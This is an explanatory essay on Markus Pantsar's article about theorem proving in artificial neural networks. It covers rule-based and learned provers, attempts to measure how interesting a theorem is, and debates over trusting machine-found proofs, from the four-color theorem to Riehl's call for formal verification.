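# Markus Pantsar on theorem proving in artificial neural networks

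## The article, the kinds of theorem prover it compares, and its reception

Computers have proved mathematical theorems since the 1950s. For most of that time, the programs followed rules that people had written, and mathematicians came to regard them as tools that were useful for some jobs and irrelevant to most. Neural networks instead extract patterns from examples. Once researchers began to train them on mathematics, philosophers had reason to return to a dispute from the 1970s and 1980s about whether a proof that depends on a computer gives mathematical knowledge.

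Markus Pantsar is a philosopher of mathematics at RWTH Aachen University in Germany. His work combines the philosophy of mathematics with cognitive science, as in his book *From Numerical Cognition to the Epistemology of Arithmetic*, the subject of KHK Aachen's workshop “Epistemology of Arithmetic”.

In *Theorem proving in artificial neural networks*, Pantsar (2024) asks what would change if computers learned to prove theorems instead of following programmed rules. The *European Journal for Philosophy of Science* received the article on 16 February 2023, accepted it on 10 January 2024 and published it that month. Pantsar argues that existing provers run their procedures reliably but cannot tell an interesting theorem from a trivial one, and that nobody knows how to write rules that would let them. A neural network might learn the difference from examples. He proposes that if such systems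 ever prove theorems by themselves, mathematicians should give their proofs the same scrutiny as human ones. He calls this the community approach.

Much of this was conditional when he wrote it. He placed the idea of a network that ranks its own theorems by interest "in the realm of science fiction". Part of the condition has since been met. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) treats the ability of language models to produce proofs as well established and examines how those proofs differ from human ones.

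### Formal proofs and the programs that handle them

A proof in a mathematics journal is an argument in prose that leaves many small steps to the reader. A formal proof includes every step, written as a finite list of statements in an artificial language. Each statement either is an axiom, assumed without proof, or follows from earlier statements by one of a fixed set of inference rules. A reader can check the proof by comparing symbols, without any mathematical insight.

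Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, give a simple example, a proof that 3 + 2 = 5 in the formal system Metamath. The system defines 4 as 3 + 1 and 5 as 4 + 1. Its library already contains the theorem that if A = B and B = C, then A = C. Substituting 3 + 2 for A, 4 + 1 for B and 5 for C splits the goal into two smaller ones, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5. The second follows from the definition of 5, and the first takes a little regrouping. Every step is symbol matching except the choice of 4 + 1 for B. Nothing in the original goal indicates that choice, so a person or program has to come up with it.

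An automated theorem prover (ATP) is a program that searches for such a derivation by itself. In the usual case, as Pantsar describes it, the user enters a set of axioms and a conjecture, all written in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists". The program then works out whether the conjecture follows from the axioms. It should also print a proof, since a "yes" alone would be of little use. The proof is a list of clauses (short formulas made of basic statements and their negations), each with a note of the inference that produced it and the clauses it came from. Many provers work by contradiction. The user adds the negation of the conjecture to the axioms, and the program searches for an inconsistency. The search may never end if the conjecture does not follow from the axioms.

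E and Vampire, two widely used ATPs, are rule-based systems, which means that people wrote the instructions behind every step, including the rules of thumb that steer the search. According to *Peano*, a paper on learning formal reasoning, a search without such guidance finds only trivial proofs even in very simple logics, because the number of possible deductions multiplies at every step.

With an interactive theorem prover (ITP), or proof assistant, a person writes a formal proof piece by piece while the machine checks each step. Users of Lean, Isabelle and Mizar have built up large shared libraries of checked results over the years. They only have to trust the program's kernel, the small core that checks each inference. The rest of the software can be large and buggy, since no proof counts until the kernel has accepted it. Polu and Sutskever put a verifier for Metamath at several hundred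 lines of code. Pantsar follows the mathematician Thomas Hales in thinking that a long proof checked this way is more certain than one that only people have read.

### From the first programs to the Kepler conjecture

Pantsar's short history of the field dates the first working program to 1954. The logician Martin Davis programmed a vacuum-tube computer to run a 1929 algorithm that decides whether any statement about the addition of natural numbers is true. The program ran badly, but it proved that the sum of two even numbers is even, which may have been the first general theorem a computer proved.

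Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw presented in 1956, did much better. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, the three-volume work in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. People judged its proof of theorem 2.85 more elegant than the original, and Newell and Simon sent that proof to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. The journal rejected it because the system of *Principia* was out of date, and apparently attached no importance to a computer having found it. Pantsar presents this as a curiosity, but it is also an early example of what he goes on to recommend, which is judging a proof on its content regardless of what produced it.

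The famous computer proofs of later decades are of a different kind. The four-color theorem states that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing the infinitely many possible maps to a finite list of configurations, which a computer then checked. Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, give the number of configurations as 1,482. The Kepler conjecture states that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges. Its proof also combined human ingenuity with a large amount of computation. Mathematicians later verified both proofs completely in interactive provers (*Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, 2026).

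Neither case involved an ATP taking axioms and a conjecture and producing a derivation. In a footnote, Pantsar mentions a rule-based program, EQP, that did this when it proved the Robbins conjecture. The conjecture says that every algebra of a certain simple kind is a Boolean algebra (the algebra of "and", "or" and "not"). It had been an open problem, though one posed by a person rather than by the program.

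### The autonomous prover, and an objection to the name

Pantsar coins the term "autonomous automated theorem prover" (AATP) for a program that works without this help. It receives only axioms and rules, and finds and proves new theorems on its own. It may also find new proofs of known theorems.

Pantsar expects the distinction between ITP and AATP to depend on how people use a program, and not necessarily on which program they use. He counts the use as interactive when a mathematician asks a prover whether a particular conjecture follows from some axioms, and as autonomous when the mathematician then lets the same prover run on and list whatever theorems it reaches. Inspecting the software would not reveal which kind of use was under way.

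By this definition AATPs have existed for decades, because any ATP can be left to generate consequences of its axioms. Yet Pantsar later writes of AATPs that "at present the technology does not exist". The two passages are consistent only if an AATP must also produce theorems worth having. His argument depends on this extra condition, and it would have been better to include it in the definition.

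Within days, Jason Rute (2024), a researcher in machine learning for theorem proving, noticed a different problem. On 23 January 2024 he started a thread named after the article on the Lean community's chat forum. After the link he added one remark, with a smiling emoji: "They consider ITPs to be ATPs, and need a new term". The new term was "autonomous ATP".

Rute is right about the vocabulary. Pantsar writes that software for automated theorem proving is usually called a proof assistant, calls Mizar an automated theorem prover, and lists Isabelle and Lean alongside Vampire and E. To people who build these systems, "automated" already means that the program finds the proof alone, so "autonomous automated" sounds redundant. Pantsar has since moved closer to their usage. In *Ethical guidelines for AI use in mathematical research*, a preprint of November 2024, he names automated theorem provers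 (ATPs) and interactive theorem provers (ITPs) separately, and notes in a footnote that the same software often does both jobs.

The argument is mostly independent of the label. Its main steps are that rule-based programs cannot recognize interesting mathematics, that learned ones might, and that mathematicians should judge the resulting proofs as they judge their own. All three can be restated in Rute's vocabulary without loss. The term "AATP" does, however, distinguish a program that has to find its own conjecture from an ordinary ATP, which is given one.

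The merged category causes two problems, though. First, Hales's case for trusting small kernels concerned HOL Light and Coq, which are proof assistants, but Pantsar extends it to "classic ATP software" in general. E and Vampire are large, heavily optimized search programs whose reliability does not rest on such a kernel, and a cautious user runs their output through a separate checker. Second, a system that receives a conjecture from a person and proves it without further help counts as interactive proving in Pantsar's scheme, along with a mathematician typing a proof into Lean line by line. This classification is awkward because a machine that settles someone else's open problem unaided has done most of what people mean by proving a theorem.

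### What the article left out

Pantsar's main example of a neural network that does mathematics is one from 2019 that solves integrals and differential equations, giving answers without proofs. He also discusses networks that select useful premises for a conventional prover. The article leaves out the networks that were already writing formal proofs.

The best known of these was GPT-f, which Polu and Sutskever built at OpenAI and described in September 2020, some 29 months before Pantsar submitted his article. They trained a language model on about three million proof steps from Metamath's library of roughly 38,000 theorems. Given a goal, the model generates 32 candidate steps. A kernel rejects the invalid ones, the valid ones produce new subgoals, and the search continues with the open goal ranked highest by the model's probabilities. In the 3 + 2 = 5 example, the model would supply the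 4 + 1. GPT-f proved 56.22% of a set of theorems held out of its training data, compared with 21.16% for the best earlier system. It also found some new, shorter proofs, which the maintainers of the Metamath library accepted. As far as Polu and Sutskever knew, no deep learning system had contributed to a formal library before.

Others followed quickly, and by September 2023 *FIMO*, a paper presenting a set of test problems, listed several, including a method that turns an informal proof into a formal outline and leaves the gaps to conventional provers. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, which appeared a week after the journal accepted Pantsar's article, says that GPT-f was the first language model of its type to succeed at theorem proving. It adds that later systems in the same line had solved ten adapted problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading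 contest for school students.

Pantsar briefly addresses this omission in his 2024 preprint, where he recalls that when he submitted the article such neural provers "were starting to be discussed" by computer scientists and had received little attention beyond them. His point about wider attention seems fair, but "starting" is harder to accept after 29 months, and the article then spent almost eleven more months with the journal. The omission was also not quite total, since he cites HOList for premise selection, and Polu and Sutskever's survey lists it under automated theorem proving. His caution about the future was not limited to philosophers. In February 2024 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard was still asking of computers, in *Mathematical Reasoning and the Computer*, "will they one day start reasoning themselves?"

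Pantsar presents the hybrid system, a neural network joined to a rule-based program, as something that people might try, but one such system, GPT-f, had already added proofs to a working library. This gap weakens the article's account of the technology more than its philosophy. GPT-f was given all its goals from outside, so it has no bearing on Pantsar's claim that the hard part is deciding whether a theorem is worth proving.

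### Reception

The article has drawn little response. Rute's thread got no replies, and only one independent paper that uses the article can be traced. *An Automated Theorem Generator with Theoretical Foundation Based on Rectangular Standard Contradiction*, by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), cites Pantsar along with three other works for the observation that automated reasoning has mostly meant proving theorems that somebody already had.

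Their own program is meant to generate theorems instead, and it illustrates the weak sense of "autonomous" well. Two statements, x and y, can be combined with their negations into four clauses: "x or y", "not-x or y", "x or not-y" and "not-x or not-y". Any three of these can be true together, but all four cannot, so any three imply the negation of the fourth. The first three, for instance, imply that x and y are both true. With n statements there are 2ⁿ clauses and many ways to divide them into premises and conclusion, and every division gives a valid theorem that needs no further checking. Xu and colleagues also prove that all the theorems from one set of statements are logically equivalent. Such a generator can produce theorems endlessly, but it has no way to identify the ones a mathematician would want to read.

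Otherwise, Pantsar himself has made the most use of the article. His preprint on research ethics refers to it for the analysis of what makes a theorem interesting, and he returned to mathematical AI in *How to Recognize Artificial Mathematical Intelligence in Theorem Proving* (2025), in the philosophy journal *Topoi*.

The lack of response to Pantsar is most noticeable in Tanswell and Berg, whose subject is very close to his. They ask whether proofs by language models can give the kind of justification that mathematics demands, and they go over the same debate about the four-color theorem. They conclude that such proofs can never provide that justification, whether people or computers check them, which is nearly the reverse of Pantsar's position. Their long list of references does not include him, and they reply to none of his arguments.

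## Can a machine tell interesting mathematics from trivial mathematics?

A prover that starts from axioms and keeps deducing never runs out of theorems. Pantsar imagines one that prints a million of them, very few of which a mathematician would want to read. He thinks rule-based provers cannot pick out those few, because nobody knows how to write the rules for it.

### Measuring how simple a proof is

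Pantsar starts with simplicity because it ought to be the easiest of a proof's merits to measure. Several researchers have used provers to search for shorter versions of known proofs, usually measuring length by the number of clauses. But clauses differ in weight, which is the number of symbols they contain, so a proof with few clauses can still have many symbols.

Suppose one proof has five clauses of 4 symbols each, and another proof of the same theorem has three clauses of 12. The second has fewer clauses, but the first has fewer symbols, 20 against 36. Combining the two measures requires choosing how much weight to give each. If each clause adds a to a proof's complexity score and each symbol adds b, the first proof scores 5a + 20b and the second 3a + 36b, so the first is simpler whenever a is less than 8b. Which proof counts as simpler therefore depends on whether an extra clause burdens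 a reader more than eight extra symbols do, which logic does not settle.

Pantsar mentions a further measure, based on a proof's shape when drawn as a graph. Each clause is a point, with arrows leading to it from the clauses it came from. A proof that keeps going back to earlier results forms a tangle instead of the line formed by a single chain of steps, even if both proofs have the same number of clauses and symbols.

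Kolmogorov complexity could replace the other measures with a single number, but no algorithm can compute that number for every string. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of "ab" repeated 500 times has low complexity because a one-line program prints it, while a typical random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself. The measure applies to proofs because a proof is also a string of symbols. If an algorithm could compute the complexity of every string, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with complexity above a million. But no program of a million symbols or fewer can print such a string, so the algorithm can't exist.

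Pantsar objects that Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable, and hard to determine even for short strings. It would be a poor guide to simplicity even if someone could compute it. A short program can go through all possible proofs in order of length and stop at the first one that ends in a given theorem. The shortest proof of any theorem therefore has a Kolmogorov complexity not much greater than the length of the theorem's statement, however long the proof is.

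None of these measures captures how hard a proof is for a person to follow, which also depends on what the person already knows. They are even less useful for judging whether the theorem was worth proving. Pantsar gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem. He thinks nobody can discuss its importance without considering its standing among mathematicians over several centuries. A program that inspects only the formula has no access to that history.

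### Programs that scored interest by rule

Pantsar writes that he knows of no software that recognizes interesting theorems by itself, apart from one exception he mentions in a footnote. The exception is AM, a program Douglas Lenat described in 1976, which used rules of thumb to rate how interesting its own findings were. Critics disputed Lenat's claims about it, and Pantsar says that researchers have largely ignored the approach since.

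The program AM worked through elementary set theory and number theory with 243 hand-written rules of thumb, as Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues recount in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025). Graffiti, from the 1980s, used similar rules to make conjectures about graphs. HR, which Simon Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh presented in 2000, built new concepts from old ones and scored them with explicit formulas. Its "applicability" score, for instance, was the share of known cases that fit a concept, and its "comprehensibility" score was higher for concepts that took fewer steps to build.

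So programmers had written rules for interest, and Pantsar's claim is historically wrong. It is more defensible if he means that the rules did not work very well. Tsoukalas and colleagues reimplemented several of HR's measures and used each to guide a program exploring number theory from a few basic notions, such as addition and divisibility. They then counted how many of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook the program reached in a minute. It reached 4.4 on average when it chose steps at random, and 8.6 when guided by comprehensibility, the best of HR's measures.

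### Learning from examples

Pantsar hopes that neural networks could judge which mathematics is interesting without an explicit definition, as mathematicians mostly do. A network trained on theorems that mathematicians value might recognize the same qualities in new ones.

Pantsar's evidence that neural networks can learn mathematics at all comes from Lample and Charton's *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* (2019). They treated integration as translation from a function to its integral, using a transformer, the design behind today's language models. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (2026) credits them as the first to apply transformers directly to symbolic computation.

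The clever part was the training data. Integration is hard, but differentiation is mechanical, so Lample and Charton generated random functions, differentiated them and gave the network the results in reverse. From x sin x, for example, a computer gets sin x + x cos x, and the network then has to find its way back. They made 40 million pairs this way. Another 20 million came from functions that existing software could integrate, and 20 million more from a rule for integrating products. With 80 million differential equations, the total was 160 million examples. (Pantsar gives "about 200 million", and names the first task as differentiation, which is the easy direction.)

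The network solved nearly all the integrals and most of the differential equations in tests of 5,000 problems per task. The comparison with Mathematica, a commercial program for symbolic mathematics, used only 500 problems per task because Mathematica was slow. With 30 seconds per problem, Mathematica solved 84.0% of the integrals. The network solved 98.4% with its first answer, and 99.6% when it could give ten candidate answers and only one had to be right. On second-order differential equations, the network solved 40.8% with its first answer, compared with Mathematica's 61.6%, but it reached 81.0% with fifty candidates.

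Davis (2019), in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, called this impressive but much overstated. Pantsar reports three of his criticisms. The first is that the network handles only a limited range of problems and fails where an expression needs simplifying first. Davis's example is the integral of sin²(e^(e^x)) + cos²(e^(e^x)). The squares of the sine and cosine of the same quantity add up to 1, so the answer is x plus a constant. Charton confirmed to Davis that the network could not have solved such problems. The second criticism is that some of the network's outputs are not well-formed expressions. The third is that the method relies on fifty years of conventional symbolic software, which helped to produce the training pairs and checked the answers.

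Pantsar leaves out Davis's stronger objection to the comparison with Mathematica, which concerns the test itself. All the integrals in the test came from differentiating random functions, so they were long expressions with short answers, which few Mathematica users need. *Symbolic integration by integrating learning models with different strengths and weaknesses* (2021) reports a score of 98.30% for Mathematica on another set of integrals. Lample and Charton's own results show how narrow the learning was. A network trained only on pairs made by differentiation solved at most 27.5% of the problems made by integrating forwards, and failed on functions as simple as x⁵ sin x. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) raises the further concern that many examples are so alike that the test problems may not have been independent of the training data.

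For Pantsar's purposes, the experiment shows that a network can learn a mathematical skill from examples without being given a rule. It is weak evidence that a network could learn taste, because anyone can check an integral by differentiating it, but there is no similar check for whether a theorem is interesting.

### Two doubts about learning taste

Pantsar acknowledges that a computer can generate millions of integrals, but mathematicians have found only a limited number of theorems interesting, perhaps too few for a network to learn from. Generating more such theorems would require a system that can produce interesting theorems, which is what he is trying to obtain. Davis ended his review with much the same point, that the method depends on huge amounts of flawless synthetic data.

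The argument assumes that a network must learn taste from scratch, using a collection made for the purpose. Later language models were instead trained on large amounts of ordinary mathematical writing, in which authors constantly show what they think matters by stating it in the introduction, naming it or calling it the main theorem.

Pantsar's second doubt is that networks learn differently from people. No student works through millions of formulas, so a network might develop different criteria for what matters. Pantsar allows that these criteria could still help shorten the list. He also mentions a suggestion that interesting theorems are rare enough to show up as anomalies in the data, although a theorem can just as easily be unusual because it is pointless.

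Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on the second doubt in *A Matter of Interest*. They asked 63 people recruited online, all with some interest in mathematics, to rate how interesting and difficult competition problems were, and gave twelve language models the same task. The squared correlation between a model's average ratings and the human averages ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78. Between two halves of the human group it was 0.72, so the best models predicted the average human rating about as well as other people did.

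The reasons matched much less well. Among the human raters, the squared correlation between a person's ratings for interest and for difficulty averaged 0.47. For the models that reason at length before answering, it was 0.9 or higher, which suggests that they nearly equated interest with difficulty. Mishra and colleagues also asked 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad how much various qualities, such as an elegant statement, mattered to them. Their answers covered the whole scale from "not important" to "very important", while most models gave only one or two different answers to each question over 50 attempts. The rating study used only 18 problems, so the exact figures are uncertain, but Pantsar's worry looks justified. A model can reach human-like verdicts in a different way from people, and its verdicts may differ from theirs on unfamiliar material.

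Pantsar proposes teaching networks in a way closer to how children learn. Researchers have trained networks to judge from images which of two groups has more items, with results similar to those of young children, and then to count. Pantsar hopes that a network trained this way under human supervision might also learn to recognize what people find interesting. He admits that when he wrote, these networks could not even add small numbers. Judging a theorem is far harder, and the recent advances in mathematical AI have come from language models instead.

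### Whether any of this is understanding

Pantsar thinks a rule-based prover's processing has nothing to do with what the theorem is about. He concludes that such programs "are not intelligent in any way", though in a footnote he deliberately leaves "intelligence" undefined. He also distinguishes intelligent behavior from intelligent inner processes, and criticizes Herbert Simon for conflating them. Simon, who helped create Logic Theorist, later wrote that the program had "solved the venerable mind/body problem".

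The distinction is sensible, but Pantsar uses it differently in the two halves of his case. He denies that existing provers are intelligent because of what happens inside them. But he wants a learned prover to rank theorems well, which is a matter of behavior, and a network could do this without any inner grasp of mathematics. He says in the footnote that an analysis of intelligence would need another paper. In January 2025 he published a paper titled *How to Recognize Artificial Mathematical Intelligence in Theorem Proving*.

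The logician and philosopher Jeremy Avigad treats understanding as a set of abilities, such as explaining a proof or adapting its method to a new problem. This makes it possible to discuss understanding without examining the inner workings of a mind or machine. In his chapter on mathematical understanding, he starts by observing that mathematicians often find several proofs of the same theorem, even though one would be enough if proofs only served to establish truth.

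This approach makes better sense of Davis's verdict on Lample and Charton's network, which he compared to "the worst possible student in a calculus class". Davis thought it was obvious that the network understood nothing. Yet his best evidence was an ability the network lacked, since it could integrate very complicated expressions but not one that a student would recognize as equal to 1.

Abilities also come in degrees, so a machine could understand some mathematics without matching a mathematician. In *The “Artificial Mathematician” Objection*, Delarivière and Van Kerkhove (2017) discuss the mathematician Paul Cohen's prediction that computers would one day replace mathematicians, but ask instead whether artificial mathematicians could join human ones as fellow inquirers. A fellow inquirer would presumably need some judgment about which questions to pursue, and researchers can test for that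 judgment.

### Tests of mathematical judgment in 2025 and 2026

Pantsar called it science fiction for a prover to rank theorems by interest. By then, the rule-based program EQP had already settled an open problem, the Robbins conjecture. Learned systems have since settled several famous ones. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that n points in a plane can form only slightly more than n pairs exactly one unit apart. Kucharski's *Solving maths won't solve intelligence* describes how an internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements with far more such pairs. Anthropic's model Claude also wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, largely by itself, in eleven days.

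People had chosen both targets long before. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, mentions both results and observes that AI has so far contributed by working toward fixed objectives, while mathematicians also decide which questions and definitions are worthwhile. He then tested how well a computer can predict which theorems mathematicians single out.

He used Mathlib, Lean's main library, and recorded three signs that a theorem had stood out: its authors listed it among the main results of a file, someone put it on a curated list such as "100 theorems", or it had a name in the documentation. For each theorem he computed features such as the length of the statement, the length of the proof and the depth of the chain of earlier results it depends on. He then fitted a simple statistical model to determine how much weight to give each feature. For comparison, he asked a general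 language model that had not been trained on these labels how significant each theorem would seem to mathematicians.

Each score below is the chance that a method gives a higher rank to a theorem that stood out than to one from the same subfield that did not. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Method of ranking | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
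| Depth of the chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| All features together | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language model, shown only the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and language model combined | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

These results weaken Pantsar's doubt about training data. The first column is based on only 3,205 main results, and the language model needed no labeled examples. The results also count against his view that explicit measures are hopeless. Single features did much better than chance, although the useful ones were signs of complexity rather than simplicity. Theorems that stood out tended to have proofs that were long relative to their statements and built on many layers of earlier work.

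Pantsar's point about history still partly holds. Knowing how often later proofs used a theorem barely improved the prediction, so most of what the features could detect was available as soon as someone had proved the theorem. But on curated lists, a language model that was also given the proofs did better than the features. Gangloff attributes this to the model's knowledge of the canon, the results that people teach and celebrate as landmarks.

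Mathlib is a much easier test than the one Pantsar had in mind, because somebody thought each theorem in it was worth writing down. A prover left to run would produce each good theorem along with many near-copies. Gangloff came closer to this by having a language model write dull variants of 1,467 notable results, for example by weakening them or restricting them to a special case. At first his features ranked the real theorem first in 62% of the groups, against 26% for guessing and 45% for the language-model judge. He then found that most of this success came from the text before the theorem in its file, which the authors had written to lead up to it. Without that text the figure fell to 33%, against 21% for guessing, and the remaining advantage did not carry over to new kinds of variant.

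Definitions were also difficult to judge. The features available at the time of writing scored only 0.609 at predicting which definitions the authors had listed as main ones, and later use was a better guide. This matters for autonomous provers because a new theory often begins with a good definition. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis complains that the profession rewards hard theorems but not definitions, and a system trained on mathematicians' choices could inherit that bias.

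Tsoukalas and colleagues tested a program that makes its own definitions and conjectures. They tried HR's formulas and also had a language model write short programs for scoring concepts, keep the ones that led to the most textbook items, and rewrite those over 64 rounds. The best programs reached an average of 24 of the 180 items, nearly three times as many as comprehensibility, and the search rediscovered prime numbers. But when the system started with only zero, the successor function and equality, the advantage almost disappeared, with 9.6 items against 8.2. It found few of the textbook's conjectures from any starting point. The best scoring programs also scored equality too highly, which filled the theory with redundant statements.

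This result partly supports Pantsar. Learned measures beat hand-written ones, as he expected, but the system learned explicit rules in readable code, which do not fit his division between rules that people write and patterns that stay implicit in a network. Because the target was a human textbook, the experiment shows that a machine can reproduce some human choices, but not whether it could make good new ones.

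Mishra and colleagues studied new problems at the level of school competitions. Three language models wrote 90 of them, the researchers removed the invalid ones by hand, and people who did not know the source rated the rest. Each model's average rating was between 59 and 63 out of 100, so the models could write problems that people found fairly interesting. They were much worse at predicting which of these problems people would like. Even the best judge's ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.34, too weak to rule out chance in a sample of that size. An autonomous prover would constantly have to make such judgments to choose among the results it produced.

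## Can a proof be trusted when the system that found it is a black box?

A prover that chose its theorems well would still have to prove them correctly. People can work out what a rule-based prover will do by reading its instructions, but they can rarely do this with a neural network. Pantsar regards this opacity as a general difficulty, separate from the technical limits of present systems.

### From an opaque network to a readable proof

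A trained network consists of millions or billions of numbers, and often people can usefully observe only its output. The black box problem is that someone who sees the network produce a theorem can't tell whether it followed the rules of proof.

Explainable AI, the field that tries to make a neural network's processing understandable, may not solve the black box problem. Lample and Charton suggested making small changes to the training data and watching how the network's answers changed. Pantsar thinks the effects could be far too complex to trace in a system that proves interesting new theorems. He also cites researchers who doubt that people can ever do more than interpret a deep network subjectively.

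Mathematicians also know very little about how people find proofs, but Pantsar points out that this doesn't worry them. A referee assesses the argument on the page, not the thinking that led to it. Someone who wants a differential equation solved may be content with the answer, whereas mathematicians expect a new theorem to come with a proof they can follow. If a network supplies one, they can judge it without knowing how the network works. Pantsar concludes that understandable proofs are a more realistic goal than transparent networks.

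This settles the matter only for the proof in question, since a system that produces one sound proof may later produce an unsound one. Pantsar accepts that learned provers may make more mistakes than rule-based ones, but he takes this as a reason to develop better ways of checking proofs rather than to avoid the systems.

### The dispute over the four-color theorem

Pantsar's argument originates in the debate about the four-color theorem. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that no mathematician had seen a proof of the theorem, because the computer's part was too long for anyone to survey. In his view, Appel and Haken had filled a gap in their proof with the result of an experiment. He concluded that knowledge of the theorem was partly empirical, like knowledge in physics, rather than a priori (based on reasoning alone).

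The philosopher Tyler Burge replied in 1998 that mathematicians rely on other people's competence all the time. Most people who know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true have never worked through Andrew Wiles's proof. Burge saw no reason why trusting a computer should make their knowledge empirical if trusting Wiles and his referees doesn't.

Others had answered Tymoczko that people also make mistakes when they check proofs by hand, so no proof is ever quite certain. Pantsar agrees with Mark McEvoy that this puts the uncertainty in the wrong place. A proof is either valid or not, but we can make mistakes in judging whether it is. A case mentioned in the mathematician Emily Riehl's talk slides, *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, illustrates this. After four years of work on the Kepler conjecture, a panel of twelve referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct. That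 figure measured the referees' confidence rather than the proof's validity.

Burge's reply helps Pantsar less than McEvoy's point does. Burge had rule-based programs in mind, and he was defending people who accept a result without checking it. Pantsar wants mathematicians to check the proof, and those who do don't need Burge's argument. It still matters for everyone else, who will believe the theorem because somebody competent examined the proof, and who therefore have to trust that check rather than the network.

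### Three kinds of output

How people can check a network's work depends on what it outputs. Pantsar describes two extremes, a bare claim and a complete formal proof, and expects most output to fall between them. In 1954, Martin Davis's program proved that the sum of two even numbers is even, a theorem simple enough to illustrate both extremes and the middle case.

Suppose a network outputs only the claim "the sum of two even numbers is even," without a proof. People can try examples, such as 4 + 10 = 14, but examples can't cover every case. To check the claim, somebody has to find a proof, so the network has saved them very little work.

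A prose proof that the sum of two even numbers is even might read: "Write the numbers as 2a and 2b. Their sum is 2(a + b), so it is even." Anyone who knows some algebra can check this by filling in what it leaves out, such as why 2a + 2b equals 2(a + b).

A formal proof leaves nothing out. If "even" means "twice some whole number", and a and b are whole numbers, it runs roughly as follows:

1. m = 2a (assumption)
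2. n = 2b (assumption)
3. m + n = 2a + 2b (from 1 and 2, by substitution)
4. 2a + 2b = 2(a + b) (distributive law)
5. m + n = 2(a + b) (from 3 and 4)
6. a + b is a whole number (sums of whole numbers are whole)
7. m + n is even (from 5 and 6, by the definition of "even")

A rule-based program can check every line. So can a patient person, as long as the list is short.

Pantsar expects neural networks to write proofs in prose, with gaps, because they learn from human proofs. Mathematicians already have a way to assess such proofs, and under his community approach a proof should face the same scrutiny whether a person, a machine or both produced it. The checkers may use computers or just read the proof. In one version of the approach, authors declare what the AI did. In the other, referees assess a machine's paper without knowing that a machine wrote it.

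### AlphaProof

In his later preprint on research ethics, Pantsar applies this reasoning to AlphaProof, a hybrid system from Google DeepMind. Its training problems came from a language model that turned about a million problems in ordinary language into roughly 100 million formal ones. AlphaProof proposes proof steps, Lean checks them, and each success improves the model for later problems. In July 2024, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry scored 28 points out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, close to gold-medal level, although some solutions took days.

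Pantsar says such a system can explain its solution because it also outputs the steps that Lean has checked. These steps may not resemble what happened inside the language model at all, and the model remains opaque. He thinks this opacity does little harm in mathematics, where people judge proofs by their logic.

"Explain" seems too strong a word. Lean's approval is an excellent reason to believe a theorem, but Pantsar himself says in the preprint that mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true, and a long list of valid steps may not show them why. The community approach was also meant for a different kind of case. AlphaProof's proofs have no gaps, so a rule-based program can do the checking that Pantsar had expected to fall mostly to mathematicians.

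### A higher standard for machines

Riehl thinks equal scrutiny is not enough. She proposes that mathematicians count an AI-generated text as a proof only if it comes with a formal version of every definition, theorem and proof. A proof assistant would have to accept the formal version, and expert referees would have to vet both the formal version and the prose.

Riehl wants to protect the literature from what she calls "vibe proving". The leading models write mathematics that always looks good, but a single small error can make the conclusion false. She edits a journal in a field where papers are often long and hard to referee. She also quotes Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields Medalist who found mistakes in his own published papers. He observed that hardly anyone checks a technical argument in detail when a trusted author wrote it and it resembles arguments known to be correct.

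Voevodsky's remark exposes an ambiguity in the community approach, because "the same scrutiny" can mean following the same procedure or reaching the same confidence. Referees who skim a colleague's routine passages rely on the colleague to have been careful. If they skim a machine's routine passages, they follow the same procedure but have less reason to believe the result, so they would have to check more to be equally confident.

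Kevin Buzzard (2025) drew attention to Riehl's proposal in *Discussion*, a thread on the Lean community's forum. Timothy Chow objected there that an argument's origin shouldn't matter once mathematicians have vetted it properly, which is very nearly Pantsar's view. Riehl replied that she had deliberately set a higher standard for machines. In her experience, a human proof has more evidence behind it than appears in the paper. The missing arguments can often be supplied, and the theorem is often true even when the written proof contains a mistake.

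Chow also doubted that anyone could clearly separate human proofs from AI proofs. He had served on a committee that gave a prize to a paper whose proof relied on a Mathematica notebook, so the proof was partly human and partly machine-made. Jason Rute added that formalizing a proof was a demanding requirement in many areas of mathematics.

Rute's objection was stronger in 2025 than a year later. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) calls autoformalization, the machine translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language, "a practical reality". His formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years and about 500,000 lines. In January 2026, Josef Urban reported 130,000 lines of formal topology after two weeks.

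### The case against any kind of checking

Riehl's standard would not satisfy Tanswell and Berg, who argue that neither checking by people nor checking by proof assistants provides properly mathematical justification. They are willing to assume that models will become more reliable than mathematicians, because they think reliability is not the issue.

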